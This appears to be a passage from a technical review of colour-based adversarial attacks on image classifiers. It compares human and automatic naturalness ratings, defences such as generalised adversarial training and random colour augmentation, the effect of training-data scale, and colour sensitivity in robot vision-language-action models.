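Random shifts, which use only two random numbers per picture, received better ratings than cAdv, which uses a colourisation network, and NCF, which uses a library of realistic colours. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because it included only each attack's successes: about 421 of the 2,966 photographs for random shifts, about 914 for cAdv and 2,735 for NCF. When an attack failed on a difficult picture, the change it would have needed to succeed was not rated, whereas NCF's set includes most of the difficult pictures.

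The appearance of the successful images supports this explanation. Fazlija and colleagues describe the random-shift images as having subtle, greyish colouring. Some of those photographs may have been dull to begin with, and the attack may have succeeded on others late in the search, when it can remove most of the saturation. A large hue shift barely shows in either case. The paper doesn't report the shifts, so readers can't check this from its results.

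These pictures are probably not typical of the attack. It succeeds on most images against ordinary ImageNet networks, often with vivid colours. The purple frogs might well receive ratings below −1.063.

A fairer comparison would use only photographs on which all three colour attacks succeeded. Fazlija and colleagues have published the ratings for each image, so someone could try this, although few photographs may qualify. Differences in how raters were screened are a less likely explanation. The researchers removed the hardest comprehension questions after the random-shift study, but those questions should have left that study with more observant raters and therefore lower ratings for altered images.

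The choice of target network may also have made cAdv's images look less natural. An attack may need to make larger changes to fool a robust network, and Fazlija and colleagues note that the colours in their cAdv and NCF images are more pronounced than in the original papers. They say the examples in the original papers may also have been selected to look good.

Qiu and colleagues' study of face pictures gives some independent support for the first reason. People chose the attacked face over the original on 45.4% of trials when the matching threshold allowed about 1 false match in 1,000, and on 39.1% when a stricter threshold allowed fewer than 1 in 10,000. Agarla and Cavallaro likewise found that ColorFool made larger colour changes against a classifier that was harder to fool.

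The argument is weaker for NCF. Random shifts and cAdv stop sooner when the model is easier to fool, so they change the image less, but NCF always runs its full search. It might therefore produce strong colours against an ordinary network too.

Fazlija and colleagues argue that their findings aren't specific to the robust network they attacked. They ran the altered images through four ordinary classifiers and found almost no relation between how real an image looked and how many of the four it fooled. The rank correlations were 0.06 for random shifts, 0.08 for cAdv and −0.03 for NCF, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. But all these images came from attacks on the robust network, so the test can't show what the attacks would have produced against a network that is easier to fool.

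Ninety-two percent of the random-shift images fooled none of the four ordinary classifiers, even though such images transferred fairly well in earlier experiments with ordinary surrogates. This mismatch is another sign that the 421 pictures are an unusual selection.

The choice of victim model may also help explain why cAdv did well in its own study and badly here. In its own study, cAdv attacked an ordinary ResNet-50, and workers who saw the images for three seconds chose cAdv's almost half the time. Here it attacked the robust network, and participants, who were warned about unnatural colours and had no three-second limit, rated its images close to "definitely modified". The question and the photographs also differed, so the two studies can't show how much the victim model mattered.

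### Why automatic scores disagree with people

A human study of one attack costs about £215 with this procedure, and many researchers use automatic quality scores instead. *ColorFool* uses NIMA, a neural network that estimates the perceived quality of a photograph without using the original for comparison. The table shows average scores for attacks on ResNet-50; higher scores are better.

| Images | Places | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
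|---|---|---|---|
| originals | 5.02 | 4.91 | 5.23 |
| random shifts | 5.05 | 5.01 | 4.80 |
| ColorFool without region rules | 5.24 | 5.05 | 5.24 |
| ColorFool | 5.22 | 5.04 | 5.24 |

Random-shift images get higher NIMA scores than the originals on two of the three data sets. ColorFool without its region rules scores as well as the full version, even though *ColorFool* calls the colours unrealistic when the rules are removed. NIMA apparently doesn't detect this fault, since a picture can be attractive and still look edited.

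Fazlija and colleagues found a more striking reversal between human ratings and automatic measures. They ranked their six attacks on eight automatic measures, giving five points for first place down to none for last. NCF, which people rated lowest, came first with 31 points. Random shifts got 21, cAdv 19, and AdvPP, which people rated highest, 17.

One of the eight measures was the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of a neural network's responses to real and altered images. A lower distance means the two sets are more alike. The distance was 147 for NCF, 548 for cAdv and 1,329 for random shifts. This ranking is the reverse of the one people gave.

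Part of this reversal is probably due to differences in the number of images. The researchers used all the successful images from each attack, and estimates of the Fréchet distance tend to be too high for small sets. The distance rises as the sets shrink from NCF's 2,735 images to AdvPP's 241, with cAdv as the only exception. Two of the other measures, recall and coverage, are higher for sets that span more of the variety in the real photographs, which is also easier with more images.

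Kernel distance, which is less sensitive to the number of images, ranks random shifts first and AdvPP second. People also rated the altered images from these two attacks highest. Using the same number of images from every attack would test the other measures better.

Measures that compare an altered picture with its original are poor at predicting how people rate single images. Fazlija and colleagues tested fifteen by checking whether higher scores went with higher human ratings. For random shifts, the best was TOPIQ, a learned quality measure, with a rank correlation of 0.46, and the worst was SSIM, at 0.07. For the NCF and cAdv attacks, the highest correlations were only 0.15 and 0.17. Jiang and colleagues used SSIM, PSNR and LPIPS to limit their uniform colour shifts, so their limits are weak evidence that people would find the results natural.

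Some disagreement is to be expected, because the raters judged each picture on its own and these measures score its distance from the original. A beige wall turned blue may look ordinary despite the large change, so even a perfect measure of visible difference would misjudge naturalness in such cases.

The researchers also gave the rating instructions to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can assess images. Rating all 2,966 photographs this way would cost about $5. GPT-4o ranked the three colour attacks in the same order as people did, with average ratings of −0.91 for random shifts, −1.41 for cAdv and −1.50 for NCF. But it gave AdvPP's images an average of +0.50, on the "real" side of the scale, while people gave them −0.52. GPT-4o could therefore cheaply reject an attack with obvious colour changes, but a high rating from it would not show that people find the images natural.

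## Why classifiers depend on colour, and how training changes it

Training makes a classifier rely more on any feature that helps separate the labels in the training pictures. If most of the frogs are green and few of the trucks are, the classifier learns to treat green as evidence for "frog", even though colour doesn't define a frog.

A rough calculation with invented figures shows how much colour can affect a classification. Suppose green dominates 80% of the frog pictures and 10% of the truck pictures, while purple dominates 1% of the frog pictures and 5% of the truck pictures. Green then favours "frog" by 8 to 1, and purple favours "truck" by 5 to 1. On a logarithmic scale, where independent pieces of evidence add up, green adds ln 8 ≈ 2.1 to the score for "frog" and purple subtracts ln 5 ≈ 1.6. Recolouring a green frog purple therefore moves the score by about 3.7 towards "truck". The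 classifier will still choose "frog" only if shape and texture together favour it by more than 1.6, which is more likely when the frog is in clear profile than when it is half hidden.

The calculation assumes that the training set contains some purple pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 5,000 training pictures per class, and perhaps none of its frogs or trucks is purple. In that case the data don't determine the odds, and the network's answer depends on how it extrapolates from other colours. A hue shift can thus cause an error either because the new colour is typical of another class or because it is absent from the training set, and attack success rates don't distinguish between the two causes.

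Classifiers seem to use colour mainly because it is available, since they can do nearly as well without it when trained on greyscale images. On CIFAR-10, Laidlaw and Feizi's greyscale-trained network was about 4 points less accurate than their colour-trained one, while Aydin and Temizel's colour-trained network lost over 7 points when given grey images. The networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but losing colour seems to reduce accuracy less when the network can adapt during training. On traffic signs, training in greyscale reduced accuracy by only 0.4 points.

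In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, a classifier labelled a green-tinted pretzel "golf cart" and a car on a blue road "tench", though the car was still plainly visible. Bhattad and colleagues conclude that classifiers associate certain colours with certain classes. The examples fit that conclusion but can't establish it, because the attack adjusted the whole colourisation network to produce the wrong label and may have exploited more than the average colour. The paper also attributes the blue to the "blue sea" in tench pictures, which is odd because tench live mainly in lakes and slow rivers. A better test would be to tint thousands of varied pictures the same green and count how many the classifier labels "golf cart".

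### Shape bias, texture bias and colour

Hosseini and Poovendran cited evidence that ImageNet networks, like people, favour shape. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* cites Geirhos and colleagues (2018), who found instead that ImageNet networks are biased towards texture, meaning fine surface patterns such as fur, scales or bark.

Both findings can be true, because a bias is always towards one cue over another. A network might rely more on shape than on colour, and more on texture than on shape. But the later finding weakens the idea that networks resist recolouring because they recognise objects by their outlines, as people do.

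Texture bias alone doesn't explain the colour attacks. A uniform hue shift turns brown fur purple but keeps the pattern of hairs, so a network that relied only on the light and dark of the fur would be little affected. Texture matters here if the network has learned pattern and colour together, so that it classifies fine green blades as grass but not fine purple ones. It also matters where the shift changes the pattern itself, since rotating hue at constant value can make two neighbouring colours almost equally bright.

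Bhattad and colleagues also built an attack on texture, tAdv. It picks a picture of the target class whose network features resemble those of the picture under attack. It then alters the attacked picture until the two have similar texture statistics, which record how often different visual features occur together. With one round of 14 optimisation steps, tAdv produced the target label on 98.0% to 99.7% of images across three ImageNet networks. But the attack also includes a term that pushes directly towards the target label, and ordinary noise attacks that do this succeed about as often, so the result is weaker evidence of texture bias than it seems. The texture statistics also partly measure colour, because they come from colour pictures.

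### Why resistance to small changes doesn't carry over

Norm-bounded adversarial training teaches a network to give the same label to every picture within a small distance of a training picture. With the limit of 4/255 common on ImageNet, rotating the hue of a burnt-orange pixel (200, 80, 40) by more than 1.5° exceeds that distance. The training does not directly constrain the network's answers for larger hue rotations.

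The training might have helped by accident if it had made the network rely on shape, but the results of Hsiung and colleagues suggest that it did the opposite. The table shows how often their single attacks succeeded on images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

| Data and training | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Contrast | Tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ordinary | 34.3% | 4.9% | 9.5% | 5.9% | 12.2% |
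| ImageNet, norm-bounded | 39.9% | 6.7% | 14.6% | 10.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 14.4% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 1.6% | 8.0% |
| CIFAR-10, norm-bounded | 19.3% | 2.6% | 11.7% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| house numbers, ordinary | 2.4% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| house numbers, norm-bounded | 4.0% | 1.3% | 14.9% | 8.0% | 10.0% |

Norm-bounded training made every attack more successful. This may be because the training noise can overwrite faint detail, which leaves the network more dependent on coarse features such as large areas of colour, light and dark. That would fit the sharp rise in the success of brightness and contrast attacks. But tilting the picture, which doesn't change any colours, also became more effective. The networks with norm-bounded training are also less accurate on clean images (62.4% against 76.1% on ImageNet), so they may classify more images by a narrow margin, and any disturbance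 can change those classifications. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

### Training on the worst colour changes

Hsiung and colleagues propose generalised adversarial training (GAT), which puts colour changes into the training itself. It minimises the average, over the training pictures, of

max L(F(x′), y)

where x′ ranges over the pictures that a chain of hue, saturation, brightness, contrast, tilt and norm-bounded noise can produce from x. In practice, the training works like this:

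1. Start from a network that has already had norm-bounded adversarial training. Training from scratch proved unstable.
2. For each batch of pictures, choose an order for the six changes, either at random or with the scheduling method.
3. Take seven gradient steps on the strength of each change, without stopping when the network makes a mistake, so that every picture goes through the full chain.
4. Adjust the network to classify the altered pictures correctly, and repeat.

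On ImageNet, this took about three days on 64 data-centre GPUs. The next table gives the accuracy of three ResNet-50 networks. AutoAttack is a standard set of four norm-bounded attacks, used here with a limit of 4/255.

| Training | Clean images | Hue attack | All five changes, scheduled | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| norm-bounded | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 28.9% |
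| GAT | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 20.9% |

GAT is almost 13 points more accurate than the norm-trained network under the hue attack, but 2.4 points less accurate on clean images and 8 points less accurate against AutoAttack. Under the hue attack, it is only as accurate as the ordinary network, which has no defence, and it is 16 points less accurate than that network on clean images. The two also score about the same under the hue attack on CIFAR-10, where the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 81.8% and GAT 81.2%, and on house numbers (93.3% and 92.5%). The hue attack has lower success rates against GAT because GAT loses less accuracy, but it does so from a lower starting point.

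GAT therefore makes sense for someone who also needs resistance to noise or to several changes at once, where the ordinary network does much worse. Even there, it does not consistently beat the norm-trained network. Of the five attacks that made one other change and then added noise, GAT resisted only the one that began with hue better than the norm-trained network did. That attack fooled 60.9% of the GAT network's correctly classified ImageNet images, against 72.3% for the norm-trained one. When the attacker changed saturation first, the figures were 59.6% for GAT and 52.4% for the norm-trained network. GAT also did no better when brightness, contrast or tilt came first.

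The hue result is also somewhat uncertain, since it varied by 2.5 points either way between runs. The test uses the same kind of gradient attack as the training, with ten steps instead of seven. Those steps cover the colour wheel coarsely, so a long random search might find hues they miss. The paper doesn't test GAT on colour changes outside the training chain, such as remapping colours with a curve or recolouring one region.

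### Random changes as a cheaper alternative

Random colour augmentation needs no attack during training, and it raised the accuracy of Hosseini and Poovendran's network to 69.1% under their attack. Hsiung and colleagues compared such augmentation with GAT on CIFAR-10. They applied the five changes to the training pictures in random order and at random strengths, then continued training a norm-trained WideResNet on the altered pictures.

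| WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 | Clean images | Hue, saturation and noise | All five changes, scheduled |
|---|---|---|---|
| norm-bounded training | 84.9% | 30.0% | 8.1% |
| the same, then random changes | 85.4% | 38.3% | 47.5% |
| GAT, random order | 83.4% | 40.2% | 67.8% |

Random changes gave about two thirds of GAT's gain against the chain of five and did not reduce accuracy on clean images. Against hue and saturation shifts followed by noise, they came within two points of GAT. The experiment may understate their benefit because the researchers generated the altered pictures in advance, and a network learns less about colour from the same altered picture in every pass than from a new shift each time.

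Random changes probably do so well on hue because a hue shift is a single number, so a few dozen random draws cover the whole colour wheel fairly densely. Attacks that adjust thousands of colours or pixels have far too many possibilities to cover this way, so searching for the worst case should matter more against them.

The augmentation also has to include the right colours. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* describes versions of a ResNet-50 trained further on images overlaid with grids of coloured polygons. Attacks using new shapes, with 5-sided and 20-sided polygons, succeeded less than 16% of the time against every version, compared with 38.7% and 46.8% against the original network. A colour scheme absent from training caused more trouble, though performance fell less for versions trained on two schemes instead of one. An overlay isn't a hue shift, but the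 result fits the idea that networks don't extrapolate well to unfamiliar colours.

### CARBEN and what norm-based rankings miss

In 2022, Hsiung and colleagues added a public leaderboard to CARBEN, their demonstration of chained attacks. It ranks models by accuracy under all five changes combined with noise. These were the top three entries for each data set at the time:

| Data | Model | Clean images | AutoAttack | Five changes | Five changes and noise |
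|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | GAT | 85.4% | 41.9% | 70.3% | 21.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | norm-bounded, with generated pictures | 85.6% | 56.9% | 22.2% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | the same method, larger network | 88.7% | 66.1% | 17.4% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet | GAT | 60.0% | 20.9% | 36.2% | 11.7% |
| ImageNet | norm-bounded, ResNet-50 | 62.4% | 28.9% | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| ImageNet | norm-bounded, WideResNet-50 | 68.4% | 38.1% | 9.8% | 1.3% |

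The scores are too old to show how current models perform. But they show that ranking models by AutoAttack could badly mislead someone who cares about colour, since the last column puts them in exactly the reverse order. GAT had a large advantage because the same group ran the leaderboard and trained the leading models on the changes the leaderboard tests.

The group also compared the two kinds of ranking across ten leading norm-trained CIFAR-10 models. CARBEN reports rank correlations of 0.16 for the five changes and 0.38 with noise included. The 0.16 is doubtful because the conference paper on GAT reports it for a different comparison, between random and scheduled attack orders. With only ten models, even 0.38 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it is also compatible with a fairly strong relation.

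### Taking colour out of the input

A defender can also remove the colour before classification, without changing the network. Greyscale conversion reduces the effect of hue and saturation shifts, but ReColorAdv showed that it can't stop an attacker who changes brightness.

The random-shift attack never changes a pixel's value, so a classifier that received only the value channel would give the same label for every shift. However, this classifier couldn't detect edges between colours of equal value, and the attacker could switch to changing value. A colouring network like that of Jiang and colleagues keeps more of the useful colour.

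### Does more training data help?

Pictures from the whole web include more purple things than CIFAR-10, so larger training sets might make networks less sensitive to colour. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested this on 36 ImageNet classifiers whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. Each picture received one random change of hue, saturation, contrast or brightness, with no search for a damaging one. Hue could take any value, and the other ranges were wide. (The printed brightness formula would turn most pictures white. Presumably a setting of 1 stands for no change, which would make the range −0.7 to +0.7.)

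The table shows a selection of success rates, again counting only images that the model first classified correctly.

| Model | Training images | Parameters | Hue | Saturation | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 26 million | 14.6% | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| Swin-L | 1.2 million | 197 million | 7.2% | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (OpenAI) | 400 million | 151 million | 27.5% | 7.6% | 20.8% |
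| CLIP ViT-L/14 (MetaCLIP, full) | 2.5 billion | 428 million | 14.5% | 3.5% | 13.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (DFN) | 2 billion | 428 million | 10.8% | 2.2% | 9.7% |
| DINOv2, smallest | 142 million | 23 million | 7.0% | 1.9% | 8.7% |
| DINOv2, largest | 142 million | 1.1 billion | 2.1% | 0.8% | 3.8% |

Hue was the most damaging of the four changes for 27 of the 36 models. Brightness was worse for eight, including all four versions of DINOv2, and one model was equally sensitive to both.

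The amount of training data doesn't by itself determine how well a model handles hue shifts. Swin-L was trained on a few hundred times fewer images than OpenAI's CLIP model and made about a quarter as many errors under hue shifts. The two larger CLIP models have the same design and similar amounts of data, but the one whose data was filtered more strictly for quality did better. The DINOv2 models all share a training set, and their sensitivity to hue falls steadily as model size increases.

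The study also fits a formula to the average success rate over six groups of attacks:

success rate = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters)

Ten times more data lowers the rate by about half a percentage point, and a model ten times larger lowers it by 12.5 points. Without adjusting for model size, ten times more data appears to lower the rate by 3.2 points, mostly because researchers tend to train larger models on larger datasets. The formula is a rough guide to colour, because colour changes are only one of the six groups. The others include geometric masks, new backgrounds, blur and drawings.

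It is also unclear from the study whether size or training method protects the best models, because the comparison doesn't control for how much random colour change each training recipe already includes. A single random change is a mild test, too. A model that gets 2.1% of pictures wrong after one random hue change might get many more wrong if an attacker searched for hues that cause errors.

### What a model loses by ignoring colour

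All these defences aim to make a model less sensitive to colour, which is a drawback when the right answer depends on colour. The clearest evidence comes from *Lights, Camera, Malfunction* (Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka, 2026), which studied vision-language-action models. These models turn camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. On three sets of simulated tasks, a coloured spotlight optimised to disrupt the arm cut one model's success rate from 58–89% to zero. Training with strong random changes, including changes to any hue, almost completely removed the effect.

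They then gave both versions greyscale pictures:

| Simulated tasks | No augmentation: colour | No augmentation: grey | Random colours: colour | Random colours: grey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 81.2% | 0.0% | 79.4% | 80.1% |
| LIBERO-Object | 89.4% | 10.0% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| LIBERO-10 | 58.4% | 0.0% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

Watanabe and colleagues conclude that the augmented model ignores colour and relies on shape and position. The table supports the claim about colour but doesn't establish a reliance on shape, because grey pictures also keep their texture. The other model had not been trained on grey pictures, and the tasks rarely require colour, so its collapse may partly reflect unfamiliarity.

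They tested a task that does require colour, in which a real robot arm had to pick up either the red or the blue one of two otherwise identical balls, as instructed. They compared the two kinds of training with their own method, ChromaGuard, which varies saturation, brightness, contrast and sharpness but never hue. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages for 80 trials under normal light. SmolVLA and π0.5 are the two robot models.

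| Model and training | Succeeded | Took the wrong ball | Failed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, no augmentation | 63 | 2 | 15 |
| SmolVLA, random colours | 39 | 37 | 4 |
| SmolVLA, ChromaGuard | 76 | 0 | 4 |
| π0.5, no augmentation | 38 | 35 | 7 |
| π0.5, random colours | 32 | 38 | 10 |
| π0.5, ChromaGuard | 41 | 39 | 0 |

After training with random hues, SmolVLA took the right ball 39 times and the wrong one 37 times, about what chance would give. When trained without hue changes, it never took the wrong ball, and it still succeeded in 71 of 80 trials under the spotlight. The results for π0.5 add little, because that model was already choosing at random before its training was changed.

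The same conflict arises in classifiers on a smaller scale. A network that ignored hue entirely would lose a useful clue for telling a red fox from a grey one. ChromaGuard avoids the problem by never shifting hue in training, so it offers no obvious protection against an attacker who shifts it. A defender against hue attacks has to choose how large a hue shift should leave the label unchanged, and that depends on the classes.

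### Why success rates differ so much between studies

In three attacks on ordinarily trained ImageNet ResNet-50 networks, the success rate rose with the number of attempts per picture. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tried one random hue per picture and fooled the network 14.6% of the time. Hsiung and colleagues reached 34.3% with up to ten gradient steps on hue, and *ColorFool* reached 89% with up to 1,000 random shifts of hue and saturation. The networks weren't identical (the first had 80.0% clean accuracy and the second 76.1%), but most of the difference in success rates probably comes from how extensive the search was.

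As on CIFAR-10, the gain from extra attempts is limited because pictures differ in how easily a new hue tips them.

The results also depend on the range of the shift. In one study, a random saturation factor from 0.1 to 1.9 fooled ResNet-50 on 2.3% of images, while the gradient attack in the other reached 4.9% with factors from only 0.7 to 1.3. The random test allowed more extreme changes, and the gradient attack searched for the worst change within a narrow range, so neither figure measures sensitivity to saturation in general.

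The hue attack of Hsiung and colleagues fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 less than half as often on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet. ImageNet has a hundred times as many classes, many of them similar, so a small loss of confidence can be enough to change the label. Its images are also much larger and show more texture, which could make colour less important and lower the attack's success rate. The effects of class count and resolution are hard to separate because nobody seems to have varied one while keeping the other fixed.

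The success rate of a colour attack can depend more on which images are tested than on the number of attempts. Hsiung and colleagues used ten gradient steps on hue to attack a norm-trained ImageNet ResNet-50, and fooled it on 39.9% of the images it had first classified correctly. Fazlija and colleagues gave the random-shift attack 1,000 trials against a ResNet-50 with the same general kind of training, and it succeeded on only 14.2% of images. A thousand random shifts should do at least as well as ten gradient steps on the same images. But Fazlija and colleagues had selected photographs that their network classified with high confidence, and a change of colour is least likely to alter those classifications.
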